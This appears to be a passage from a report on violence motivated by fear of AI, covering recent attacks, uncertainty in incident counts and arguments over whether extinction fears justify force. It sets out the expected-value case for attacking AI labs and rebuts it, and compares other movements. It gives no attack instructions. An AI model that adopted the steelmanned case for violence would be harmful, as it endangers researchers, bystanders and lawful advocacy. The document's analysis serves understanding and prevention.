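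HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* cites the Zizians, threats against data centers and the attack on Altman as reasons for growing concern about anti-technology extremism. But the choice of victims in the Zizian case suggests that opposition to AI did not motivate the killings. A landlord, a member's parents and a Border Patrol agent had no role in building AI, and killing them could not have delayed it. Prosecutors have alleged that the landlord's killer wanted to stop him from testifying, which would be an ordinary criminal motive. The agent died after a traffic stop.

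Worry about AI probably helped bring some of the group's members together, and believing that the world is at stake might make a person more willing to take extreme steps in other disputes. This worry would then be part of the group's history, but that would not make it the reason for any particular killing.

### Whether this is the start of a new terrorist cause

A few scattered attacks may remain isolated or may begin a campaign. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* on October 22, 2026. In it, McCabe (2026) considered the AI cases alongside the history of how and why new terrorist causes emerge. That is better than drawing a trend line through the AI cases alone, because there are too few of them and two of the most serious happened in the same week.

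A cause can spread through writing. Theodore Kaczynski worked alone, but newspapers published his manifesto in 1995, and people kept reading it long after his arrest the following year. In 2011 a group called Individualists Tending to the Wild appeared in Mexico, borrowed heavily from his ideas, and began claiming responsibility for attacks on scientists and universities.

The document attributed to Moreno-Gama could in principle have the same effect. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he asked others to join his movement. The evidence described in the Montreal case doesn't suggest that the vandals were responding to him. But several months is a short time for such an effect to appear, and publicity around a trial could bring his ideas to more people.

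A cause can also grow when people with different complaints begin to blame the same enemy. The Soufan Center found that anti-AI commentary often combines complaints about concentrated wealth, automation, electricity rates and the environment with a belief that local officials don't care. An earlier briefing by The Soufan Center (2025) reported that calls to destroy data centers before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common narratives in the discussions it examined. A shared target would make it easier for these people to cooperate even if they disagreed about what was wrong with AI. It might also produce quarrels, since moving a building can satisfy someone who objects to having it nearby but not someone who expects extinction.

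The record looks more like a set of separate incidents than the early stage of a campaign. The suspects apparently had different fears, they attacked different kinds of target, and no public evidence connects them with one another. The most worrying feature is the alleged call for imitators, because only a few people would need to act on it.

### Why the count is uncertain

Even a careful count requires guesses about motives. A person who attacks a data center may be angry about AI, a local tax deal and a recent divorce, but mention only AI because it sounds the most important. Conversely, police might record an attack as a neighborhood dispute when AI was part of the reason. Sorting each case under one motive makes people's reasons look simpler than they were.

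Mental illness raises a similar difficulty. Some researchers would exclude an attack by someone in psychosis because illness explains it better than politics does. Others would include it because illness alone doesn't explain the choice of victim. There are so few cases that excluding Moreno-Gama's would remove the only attack on a person for which fear of extinction is a well-supported motive.

Some incidents are probably missing from the record. A company whose equipment has been damaged may keep quiet to avoid encouraging imitators or alarming investors, and an outsider may be unable to tell sabotage from theft or an accident. There is no global database of such attacks, so most counts rely on news reports, and English-language reporters cover San Francisco more closely than most of the world.

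Security spending is a poor substitute for the missing data. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* notes that SpaceX paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in a year, twice as much as two years earlier. But Musk has angered people over many things besides AI, and a company can hire guards in response to news stories as well as to threats it has received.

False claims can inflate the count of attacks. Mexican investigators have attributed most of the attacks claimed by Individualists Tending to the Wild, an anti-technology group, to other groups or to ordinary crime.

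The record also depends on which attacks count as linked to AI. During the September 2025 protests in Nepal, demonstrators angry about corruption and a ban on social media set fire to a data center in Kathmandu, disrupting internet access across the country. More than 70 people died in the unrest, so including it would make it by far the deadliest event on the list, but the Soufan Center notes that the building was not an AI data center. People have also wrecked robots and self-driving cars out of irritation, for fun or as a political statement. Most of that damage is probably weak evidence of fear of AI.

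Finally, officials and journalists choose the words that later researchers search for. Ward called the fire at Altman's gate "a property crime, at best," according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*, while the district attorney called it a targeted attack and charged attempted murder. The US attorney said he would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. *Fortune* ran a profile by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, under a headline that called the suspect an "AI doomer," a mocking term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The term covers many peaceful people, and using it in a crime story encourages readers to connect them with the crime.

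Arrest figures can mislead in the same way. Wilkins reports that US police have arrested scores of people who protested against data centers or defied local leaders at public meetings. Counting those arrests as anti-AI violence would make a small number of attacks look like a wave.

### The count by motive, and whether anyone has died

The table sorts the cases by their most likely motive. "Attacks on people" includes foiled plots and attacks on occupied homes. A dash means no clear case is known, though some may have gone unreported.

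| Threat model | Threats and alarms | Property damage | Attacks on people | Campaign, mass unrest or war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and extinction | Kirchner, 2025 (no attack followed); OpenAI headquarters, April 2026 (alleged) | – | Altman's home, April 2026 (alleged; no injuries) | – |
| Local or personal harm | – | – | Gibson's home, April 2026 (no reported injuries) | – |
| Mass job loss | – | – | – | – |
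| Seizure of power, gradual loss of influence, or misuse | – | – | – | – |
| A rival state's dominance | – | – | – | – |
| Hostile to AI, but the particular fear is unclear | – | Two buildings in Montreal, September 2026 | – | – |
| Link to AI doubtful or disputed | – | – | White House event plot, June 2026 (foiled); deaths connected with the Zizians, 2022–2025 | – |

Investigators have not firmly tied any killing to fear of AI. The Zizian deaths are the main possible exception, but the known facts about the victims make AI an unlikely motive. Kaczynski, who killed three people between 1985 and 1995, warned in his manifesto that humans might come to depend on the decisions of intelligent machines, but he was fighting industrial technology as a whole. The absence of such deaths is partly luck, given the shots fired in Indianapolis and what Moreno-Gama allegedly intended.

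## Fear of extinction and the argument from high stakes

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, some critics said that warnings of human extinction from AI lead naturally to violence. Others said that the people giving these warnings must not believe them, because they remained peaceful. Both accusations depend on the argument that if AI will probably kill everyone soon, almost anything that prevents it is permitted.

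### The argument at full strength

Most people accept violence to prevent harms much smaller than extinction. They think a police officer may shoot a gunman to save a hostage, and that the Allies were right to fight Nazi Germany. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and rule out every later generation. Someone who accepts violence in those cases seems to need a special reason to reject it as a way to prevent extinction.

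*Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, a thread on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, puts the argument in terms of expected value, which means weighting each possible result by its probability. The person who began the thread argued that if doom is nearly certain, any action with some chance of preventing or slowing it is worth trying. By this reasoning, violence would only have to delay the companies while researchers looked for a way to make AI safe or governments negotiated.

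The argument has four premises:

- AI will probably kill everyone, and soon.
- Preventing that matters more than almost anything else.
- Violence would make it less likely.
- No lawful method would do the job.

Anyone who accepts all four premises seems bound to accept violence. Some critics conclude from this that people who say they expect extinction can't mean it, since they stay peaceful.

### Who presses the argument

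The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collected examples of the backwards version of the argument from social media. One post called it incoherent to believe that Altman will probably cause human extinction but that nobody may use force to stop him. Others called peaceful believers cowards or asked why they had not attacked a data center. Mowshowitz, who shares the fear of extinction, sees this as a trap, because believers who endorse violence are treated as a threat the authorities must stop, while those who reject it are dismissed as frauds.

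Other critics think the believers are sincere and blame the ideas. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026), the investor Garry Tan called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. According to the NonZero Newsletter, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that putting such dark ideas into the world has consequences. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's online posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalized him over a long period.

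Some of this criticism got facts wrong. Tan called the suspect a member of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, but PauseAI says he had no role in the group and had only posted on its public chat server. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* counted a second incident near Altman's home that weekend as part of the same wave of violence, but OpenAI told reporters that incident had no connection to Altman.

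Three years before the attack, the intellectual historian Émile Torres made a broader criticism in Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023). Torres fears that people can use the promise of an enormously valuable future to excuse doing wrong in the present. The criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and longtermism, the view that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now. Many people who worry about extinction from AI came to that worry through these movements.

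Torres gives an example of how this might happen. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argued that a person could do good by taking a well-paid job at a harmful company and giving the money away, because somebody less generous would otherwise take the job. MacAskill anticipated the objection that the same reasoning would justify becoming a concentration camp guard, and replied that some jobs are too immoral for anyone to take. Torres thinks MacAskill never gave a good reason for drawing the line there. Similarly, the worry about violence is that people who reason mainly from consequences may say they would never kill, but have no firm principle that stops them.

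Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* compares fear of extinction from AI with apocalyptic movements such as the Islamic State, whose followers believed that ordinary ethical rules no longer applied at the end of the world. The comparison is a useful warning about that kind of reasoning, but it is a poor fit for most people who fear AI, because they want to prevent the end of the world and have not said that ordinary ethical rules no longer apply.

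These critics make two different claims. The social media posts claim that violence follows logically from a belief in extinction, while Lehane and Weiss-Blatt claim that talk of extinction helps cause violence. Showing that violence doesn't follow from the belief would rebut only the first claim, because people can still act on a bad argument.

### Why the stakes do not decide the matter

The best-known reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he accepts that AI is likely to kill everyone but denies that unlawful violence could prevent it. He writes that a parent whose child has cancer could kill a hundred puppies and the child would still have cancer. This is true however sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

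A little algebra shows why. Let *s* be the chance that a violent act causes a real delay in AI development, and *g* the amount by which such a delay would raise humanity's chance of survival. Let *b* be the amount by which the backlash would lower that chance. The act changes the chance of survival by

*s* × *g* − *b*

and it helps only if *s* × *g* is larger than *b*. To include the stakes, multiply the whole expression by the value of humanity's survival. That makes the result bigger, but it can't turn a minus into a plus.

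Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of causing a real delay (*s* = 0.01), and the delay would raise the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point (*g* = 0.001). The expected gain is then one in 100,000. If the backlash lowers the chance of survival by one in 10,000, the loss is ten times the gain. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected gain is 80,000 lives and the expected loss is 800,000. Counting future generations would multiply both figures by the same factor, so the net loss would be even larger.

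These numbers are invented, so the argument depends on whether real ones would be similar. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect a small gain. If the head of a leading AI company tried to shut it down, the owners would find a new head. If one company disappeared, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought, since chipmakers sell all they can produce. Its researchers would move to those rivals, and somebody else would make each missing discovery a few months later. Closing 5% of AI research would add less than 5% to the time available, because research teams work in parallel and many are looking for the same things.

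The backlash to an attack could make it easier to dismiss everyone who warns about extinction, including scientists and lawmakers who want regulation. Companies and governments may also respond with more secrecy, which makes public oversight harder. In the LessWrong thread, one participant guessed that a very successful cyberattack might slow AI by a week and set diplomacy back by years. Another pointed out that the wars after September 11 had far greater effects than the attacks. Even a failed attack brings backlash, without the gain the attackers wanted.

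The size of the backlash is uncertain. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed research on protests, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. On the numbers above, the expected harm from a 40% chance of that backlash would still be four times the attack's benefit.

A more serious objection is that anyone can choose different numbers. If *s* and *g* were both ten times higher, the expected gain would be one in 1,000, ten times the assumed loss. But *b* would change too, because an attack damaging enough to delay the whole industry would frighten governments and the public far more than a burned gate did. Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that an attacker might hope to scare people out of AI work. Frightened researchers could instead move to guarded government projects, where outsiders would have less influence over them.

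Torres's worry still has some force, because although high stakes can't turn a harmful act into a helpful one, they can outweigh every consideration that doesn't grow with them, such as a prison sentence or the lives of a few victims. Someone who convinced himself that *s* × *g* was even slightly larger than *b*, and who cared only about the total, would have no reason to hold back. The calculation is therefore a poor safeguard on its own, because it depends on a single person getting very difficult estimates right.

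### The other premises

The premise that AI will probably kill everyone soon is disputed, and treating extinction as certain would weaken the argument for violence, because no act could prevent a certain extinction. If extinction is only very likely, some chance of survival remains. A participant in the LessWrong thread thought survival was most likely to come from international agreements and from companies taking the danger more seriously, and that violence would damage both.

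The person who began the thread answered that agreements take time, so anything that slows AI also gives diplomats longer to work. That would be a good point if attacks caused long delays and didn't harm the diplomacy. But the other participant estimated that attacks would gain a week and lose years. If that is right, diplomats would end up with less time.

The claim that no lawful method would work is plausible to someone who sees AI companies spending heavily on politics. Yudkowsky replies that only law could work, because superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other. A ban would therefore have to apply everywhere, and only states can impose one. (He also thinks states should enforce such a ban by force if necessary, but that is a separate matter.) He gives a small example of lawful persuasion working. When the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centers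 asked for his opinion, he objected that AI built abroad would be just as dangerous, and they later added limits on exporting AI chips. Yudkowsky is unusually prominent, so most people could not expect the same attention.

Even if every lawful way to prevent extinction failed, that would not make violence effective. It could hurt people without making extinction less likely.

Staying peaceful doesn't show that people who say they fear extinction from AI are insincere. In the years after 1945, many people expected a nuclear war that would kill their families. As Yudkowsky notes, they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines, and nobody concluded that they weren't afraid. They supported treaties, which did more to reduce the danger. Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show *Doom Debates*, argues that people who fear AI do act as though the danger is urgent, without calling for lawless violence.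 Some have given up careers or accepted arrest at sit-ins. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. If most people who approve of violence never commit any, we can infer very little about a person's beliefs from the fact that they stay peaceful.

If a sincere belief that the stakes are high were enough to justify violence, it would also justify violence by AI's supporters against its opponents. Some enthusiasts think that AI will cure fatal diseases and that anyone who delays it is therefore responsible for patients' deaths. Mowshowitz reports that a few have used this reasoning to threaten people who oppose AI, and the AI critic Gary Marcus said that an investor had called for violence against him.

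### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nearly everyone who fears extinction judges the question correctly, a few people won't. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why a few can be enough to cause harm. It covers situations in which any one of many well-meaning people could act alone in a way that affects everybody. One example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits on his Australian estate in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other settlers could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

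Suppose an act is harmful, and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. If *N* people judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 1,000 people each independently have a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%, even though 99% of the group can be expected to judge correctly. Nobody in this model has to be selfish, biased or mad for this to happen, because whoever makes the largest mistake decides the outcome.

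Small groups have the same problem. In one example, people estimate the value of an act whose true value is −1, and their estimates are typically off by about 1 in either direction. A person deciding alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

The figure of 1% is much too high for violence over AI. The earlier estimate that about 2% of American voters both call extinction likely and rank AI among their top issues implies roughly five million people, and the public record contains one alleged attack by someone with this fear. Most people who concluded that violence was justified would still not commit it. But even if each of the five million had only a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly concluding that violence was justified and acting on it, the chance of at least one attack would be over 99%. A single attack is therefore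 very weak evidence of what the rest think.

The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but people who worry about AI read the same books and follow the same forums, so their errors are probably linked. That makes it more likely that nobody acts, because a good argument against violence reaches most of them. It also makes it more likely that, if a bad argument became popular, many would act together in a campaign rather than as isolated attackers.

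Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back more than they would if the choice were theirs alone. In another version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the act seems to have any positive value. If four people could do it, each should go ahead only if the value seems to be at least 1, the size of a typical error in estimating it. Millions of people share the fear of AI, including experts who have studied it for decades, and nearly all of them have decided against violence, so anyone who concludes that violence is justified has evidence that they have made a mistake.

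They also suggest leaving such decisions to laws, votes or other shared institutions, and sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." A person can still believe that everyone else is wrong about AI and argue the point in public. If those affected had to agree first, an attack meant to prevent human extinction would need consent from humanity as a whole, and polls don't suggest that people would give it.

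Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a good objection, which is that many admired people in history acted alone against the opinion of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues from such cases that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. Whoever is right, Ellsberg published information that others could then check and debate. The curse is worse for an act that can't be undone, such as a killing.

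The curse also applies to restraint, because some things work only if everyone cooperates. For example, one attacker can badly damage a movement's reputation for peacefulness overnight, even if thousands of people have maintained it for years.

### The ethics of defensive harm

Many people would reject an attack on an AI researcher without doing any of this arithmetic. The ethics of self-defense and defense of others explains their reasons more fully. Techdirt quotes Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder who later disappeared, as saying that his group had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI, since letting it build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of people he loved. He was claiming to defend others. Philosophers and lawyers usually test such claims against five requirements: proportionality, prospect of success, necessity, imminence and liability. They disagree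 about the details, but on the usual view a claim must meet all five.

The argument from high stakes is strongest on *proportionality*, which requires that the harm prevented be large enough to justify the harm done. If killing one person would save eight billion, few people would call it disproportionate. But the comparison has to use the harm the act can be expected to prevent. An attack that makes extinction slightly more likely prevents no harm on balance, so no benefit offsets the victim's death.

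*Prospect of success* requires a reasonable chance that the force will stop the threat. One reader thought Yudkowsky's comparison with puppies was too easy, since puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while an attacker sees an AI executive as one of the causes of the danger. The reader suggested a closer comparison, a crusader against cancer who bombs nuclear power plants. That person links the plants to cancer, but bombing them still wouldn't cure anyone.

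Some philosophers think a prisoner in a death camp may strike a guard even if doing so can't save anybody, because the guard is taking part in murder and resisting affirms the prisoner's dignity. This argument is hard to extend to AI researchers because, unlike the guard, they don't intend the deaths they might cause, and many of them think AI won't cause extinction.

Force also has to be *necessary*, which means that no less harmful method would work as well. Campaigning, lawsuits and treaties are less harmful, and they have a better chance of working everywhere at once. Even if they would fail too, an act that doesn't prevent the harm can't be necessary to prevent it.

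The law generally allows defensive force only against an imminent threat, because before the last moment there is usually time to call the police or for the attacker to change course. But suppose a kidnapper plans to kill a hostage next week, and the hostage's only chance to escape is tonight. In this well-known problem case for the rule, many people think the hostage may use force now. A person who expects superintelligence in two years might claim to be in the same position. However, the hostage knows who plans to kill them and that escaping will prevent it, while nobody can say which company would build a superintelligence that escapes control, or when it would become too late to stop one.

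The hardest requirement to judge is *liability*, which means that the target must have done something that removes the ordinary protection against being harmed. Executives who keep building a product they believe could kill everyone bear more responsibility than people who have never considered the possibility. If Alex Turner is right that many researchers think they may be building such a product, the same applies to them. But each researcher contributes only a little, and some joined because they thought they could make AI safer. An attack on a home or an office would also endanger families, guards and cleaners, who bear no responsibility.

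Responsibility for a danger would not be enough to justify force anyway. A drunk driver is to blame for speeding toward a crowd, and a bystander may use force to stop the car. Shooting the same driver at home the next morning would protect nobody. It would be punishment, and a bystander has no right to decide on punishment in a country with courts.

One of Yudkowsky's readers disputed the idea that only states may use force. The reader argued that Parliament's cause in the English Civil War was legitimate because Charles I was breaking the rules that Parliament upheld, and that people with no other recourse against a deadly threat can be expected to defend themselves. This is a reasonable objection to obeying every government in all circumstances. But Parliament was a large representative body that argued its case in public for years. It is a poor precedent for a person acting alone against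 AI companies in a country with elections, a free press and a legislature that could regulate those companies quickly.

### What the protest groups forbid

The main organizations that campaign against extinction from AI all reject violence, and some have detailed rules about it. PauseAI US, an American group led by Holly Elmore, makes its volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law, according to a statement reproduced with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Organizers check protest signs beforehand and turn away any with words or images that someone could read as violent, such as blood. They also assign a volunteer to make sure the protest doesn't block the sidewalk.

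Stop AI began as a reaction to this caution. According to PauseAI US, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law by, for example, chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. The disagreement was about civil disobedience, not about hurting people, and Stop AI has called itself nonviolent from the start. JBizNews' *Pause AI and Stop AI* reports that the group removed both founders in 2025.

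Stop AI had to apply its principle in November 2025, when it expelled Kirchner. In its own account, also reproduced with the WIRED article, the group said that the argument was over access to its money, which it kept from him, and that he had made statements renouncing nonviolence. When he disappeared, the group raised the alarm. It also published an appeal telling him that its members cared about him and that he had not yet done anything irreversible.

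Expelling someone in this state is difficult. A group can't keep a member who has attacked another member, but once he is out, his friends have fewer chances to notice how he is doing and talk him down. Stop AI tried both to remove Kirchner and to look out for him, meeting him after the assault and staying in contact for several days.

The suspect in the Altman case was much less involved in the movement. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and never attended an event. None openly called for violence, though moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements people would still be frightened, but they would be acting alone with nobody to urge restraint. PauseAI has an interest in making this argument, but it fits the earlier finding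 that nonviolent radicals were more likely than terrorists to have joined protests. The case also shows the limits of such rules, which bind volunteers but have little influence on strangers who read the group's messages online.

Critics answer that a group can forbid violence and still make it more likely. Weiss-Blatt told *Fortune* that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps raising the stakes (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should be free to say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect, but he wants them to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil. Research by Tausch and colleagues gives some support to this distinction, since contempt for opponents predicted violent attitudes more consistently than anger did.

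### Why a sound rebuttal may not restrain everyone

The case against violence is strong, but it is most persuasive to people who want to reduce the risk of extinction and are calm enough to consider how. Kruglanski's research suggests that somebody may also attack out of a desire to matter, since saving humanity is about as significant a role as a person could imagine. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026), the man accused of attacking Altman's home had called himself a "butlerian jihadist" on Instagram, a reference to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Arguing that executives are replaceable does not offer someone who wants such a role another way to matter.

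The taunt about insincerity may do harm by presenting violence to frightened people as proof of courage and peaceful work as a pose. In one post Mowshowitz collected, the writer said they would rather look like a dangerous radical than a feckless fraud. Yudkowsky warns young readers that people who goad them toward violence expect it to damage the readers' cause. That is probably true of some taunters, while others are only trying to win an argument.

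A desperate person may also reject the estimates. Someone who has slept badly for weeks and thinks constantly about the death of a sister or a child is likely to overrate any action that seems to offer relief, and to treat doubts about it as excuses. The backlash is easy to discount because it is spread over years and involves politicians and strangers, while the target is a specific person.

Severe mental illness can make it impossible to persuade someone by argument. Yudkowsky says mental illness is so common that no movement can prevent every attack. If one in a thousand people had a severe crisis each year, that would include 5,000 of the five million Americans most worried about AI, and nearly all of those 5,000 would hurt nobody. Treatment, or a relative who notices that something is wrong, would help such a person more than a better argument.

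### The six conditions

The fear of extinction meets some of the six conditions more fully than any other fear of AI, and others hardly at all.

| Condition | How far the fear of extinction meets it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | Completely, for those who believe it | Doubt that it will happen |
| A near deadline | Strongly, for people who expect superintelligence within a few years | Nobody knows the date |
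| A reachable culprit | Strongly, since a few companies have famous leaders | Others would continue their work |
| Lawful routes that seem closed | Partly, and more so if governments do nothing | Laws, treaties and protest are still available |
| An act that seems to help | Weakly | Violence would probably gain little time and set back regulation |
| A group or moral code that permits it | Very weakly | The main campaign groups forbid violence and report members who threaten it |

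The top half of the table shows why the fear looks so dangerous to people who don't share it. These critics see an enormous harm, a short deadline and a list of well-known names, and assume that the bottom half must follow. Most believers have thought about the bottom half for longer than their critics have.

The lack of moral permission for violence matters most when the violence would be large-scale. One person can invent a private moral code, as Kaczynski did, but a campaign needs recruits, money and people who will keep a secret. Anyone who tried to start one within the present groups would risk having friends report them to the police. That could change if a faction came to believe that politics had failed for good and that violence had started to work. The faction would probably give up on politics first, because a few lost votes could be enough, while believing that violence works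 would require an attack that visibly slowed AI down.

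## Other movements that feared mass death

Fear of AI is too recent to show how often people who expect a catastrophe turn to violence, but older movements have a longer record. Many American opponents of abortion believe that mass killing is happening around them, and many opponents of nuclear weapons in the 1980s expected to die in a war. The table gives rough figures for five groups. The numbers of believers are the least certain.

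| Movement | Period | People who shared the belief | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion (US) | 1977–2024 | About 35 million who wanted it illegal in all cases | 37 murders and attempted murders, 245 bombings and arsons | 11 |
| Radical environmentalism and animal rights (US) | 1976 to about 2012 | Up to 130 million who think animal testing is wrong | 189 to over 1,100, depending on what counts | 0 |
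| Climate activism (worldwide) | Since about 2018 | Hundreds of millions | Scattered sabotage | None clearly due to this motive |
| Opposition to nuclear weapons (North America and Western Europe) | Mostly the 1980s | Tens of millions | A few, including a bombing that injured ten | None clearly due to this motive |
| Aum Shinrikyo (Japan) | 1989–1995 | About 10,000 members | Several murders and at least two nerve-gas attacks | Nearly 30 |

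### Opposition to abortion

To someone who thinks abortion is murder, American doctors kill roughly a million children a year, legally and in public view. This belief fits the six conditions better than the fear of extinction does because, in their view, the harm is already happening, the culprits are local, and stopping one doctor might seem to save particular lives.

The counts in the table come from the *NAF 2024 Violence & Disruption Report* by the National Abortion Federation, which represents abortion providers and has tracked attacks on them since 1977. The federation also recorded about 34,000 arrests at clinic blockades and more than a million cases of picketing, so even among people who felt strongly enough to stand outside a clinic, very few attacked anyone. Not all clinics report to the federation, so smaller incidents are undercounted, but it is unlikely to have missed a murder.

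Nobody murdered an abortion provider in the first twenty years after *Roe v. Wade* legalized abortion nationwide in 1973. Then seven of the eleven murders took place between 1993 and 1998. They count as a sustained campaign under this report's definition of large-scale violence, although only a handful of men carried them out, most of them acting alone.

By 1993, mass blockades had failed to end abortion, and a small group of activists had developed a moral code that permitted killing. That year, about thirty of them signed a statement by Paul Hill, a former minister, that any force legitimate in defending a born child was also legitimate in defending an unborn one. The following year, Hill shot and killed a doctor and the doctor's escort. Although the large anti-abortion organizations condemned such murders, Hill had found enough approval elsewhere to act.

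Congress responded in 1994 with the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, which made it a federal crime to use force, threats or obstruction against people seeking or providing abortions. The National Abortion Federation says that violence fell by 30% afterwards. Some of this was probably due to the law, since blockaders had previously risked little more than a small fine for trespassing. But six of the seven murders of the 1990s happened after the president signed it. The heavier penalties seem to have deterred people willing to block a clinic more than those willing to kill.

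More recent events partly test the law's effect. According to the National Abortion Federation's *NAF 2025 Violence & Disruption Report*, President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the FACE Act in early 2025, and the Justice Department said it would enforce the law only in extraordinary circumstances. That year death threats rose from 38 to 81, blockades from one to six, and arsons from none to four. Some of those pardoned invaded clinics again. The federation blames weaker enforcement, heated politics and the ease of finding personal information online. The rise in arsons is weak evidence for the role of enforcement, because clinics had reported three arsons in 2023, when the government was still enforcing the law.

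Political success did not end the violence either. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, the federation saw an immediate rise in arsons, burglaries and death threats. Lawful progress may keep many people from turning to violence, but those who already accept violence do not necessarily stop when their side wins.

### Environmentalists, animal-rights activists and the climate

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) were loose networks of small cells that burned or vandalized property they connected with harm to nature or animals. HSToday counts 189 attacks over more than three decades and no deaths. In 2004 the FBI told Congress that these and similar groups had committed more than 1,100 crimes since 1976, a count that included minor vandalism. One arson at a Colorado ski resort in 1998 caused $12 million in damage.

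Both networks told their members to avoid hurting people, and this rule probably explains most of the difference from the anti-abortion record. Avoiding deaths also took luck, since a fire can kill a firefighter or somebody asleep in a building. Other animal-rights activists were less careful. In 2008 someone firebombed a biologist's home in Santa Cruz, California, while his family was inside, but they escaped.

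HSToday credits the decline of these networks to the crackdown on terrorism after September 11 and to Operation Backfire, an FBI investigation that ran from 2004 to 2008. Small cells are hard to find from outside, but one informer can expose many people. In Operation Backfire, one participant agreed to secretly record his former friends, and most of the people charged pleaded guilty.

The number of sympathizers seems to have had little to do with the amount of violence. Gallup (2026) found that 48% of US adults consider medical testing on animals morally wrong, which would be about 130 million people. Few of them regard it as mass murder, so they are a poor comparison for people who expect everyone to die.

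Climate activists are a better match for people who fear AI, since scientists support their warnings and the activists often speak of a deadline. In Hickman and colleagues' 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed." Yet groups such as Extinction Rebellion have mostly blocked roads and accepted arrest. Some despairing people have harmed themselves instead of others, including David Buckel, an American lawyer who killed himself in protest in 2018.

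Predictions that the climate movement would turn violent have so far mostly been wrong. In a 2017 article cited by HSToday, the writer Jamie Bartlett predicted that the next wave of extremists would be green. In 2021 the Swedish academic Andreas Malm argued in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* that climate activists should destroy property. The book was widely read, but few activists followed its advice. The deadliest attackers to use environmental arguments were white supremacists, such as the man who complained about overpopulation and murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. His choice of victims shows that racism mattered far more to him than the climate.

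Disruptive protest may have helped limit violence over climate change by giving very worried people something more dramatic to do than sign a petition. Blame for climate change is also spread over billions of people who drive, heat their homes and eat meat. That restraint is weaker for advanced AI because the blame falls on far fewer people.

Sabotage can endanger lives even when the saboteurs say they are only attacking a system. In January 2026 the Volcano Group, anarchists who oppose modern technology, cut off power to more than 45,000 homes and four hospitals in Berlin, according to HSToday.

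### Nuclear weapons

In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York to demand nuclear disarmament, and polls at the time found that roughly 70% of Americans wanted a freeze on new weapons. A nuclear attack could have killed most of the marchers within an hour.

The most radical wing of the movement against nuclear weapons was largely pacifist. From 1980, the Plowshares activists, many of them Catholics, broke into weapons plants and bases, hammered on missile parts and waited for the police. Two notable exceptions occurred in 1982. Direct Action, a small Canadian anarchist group, bombed a Toronto factory that made parts for cruise missiles, injuring ten people. In Washington, Norman Mayer, 66, threatened to blow up the Washington Monument unless the country began a serious debate about nuclear weapons. Police shot him dead and later found that he had no explosives.

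Opponents of nuclear weapons could reach fewer of the people they blamed than opponents of abortion could, because governments and armies controlled the weapons. They also had evidence that political action could work. Public alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. People who fear AI today can point to fewer such successes.

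### Aum Shinrikyo

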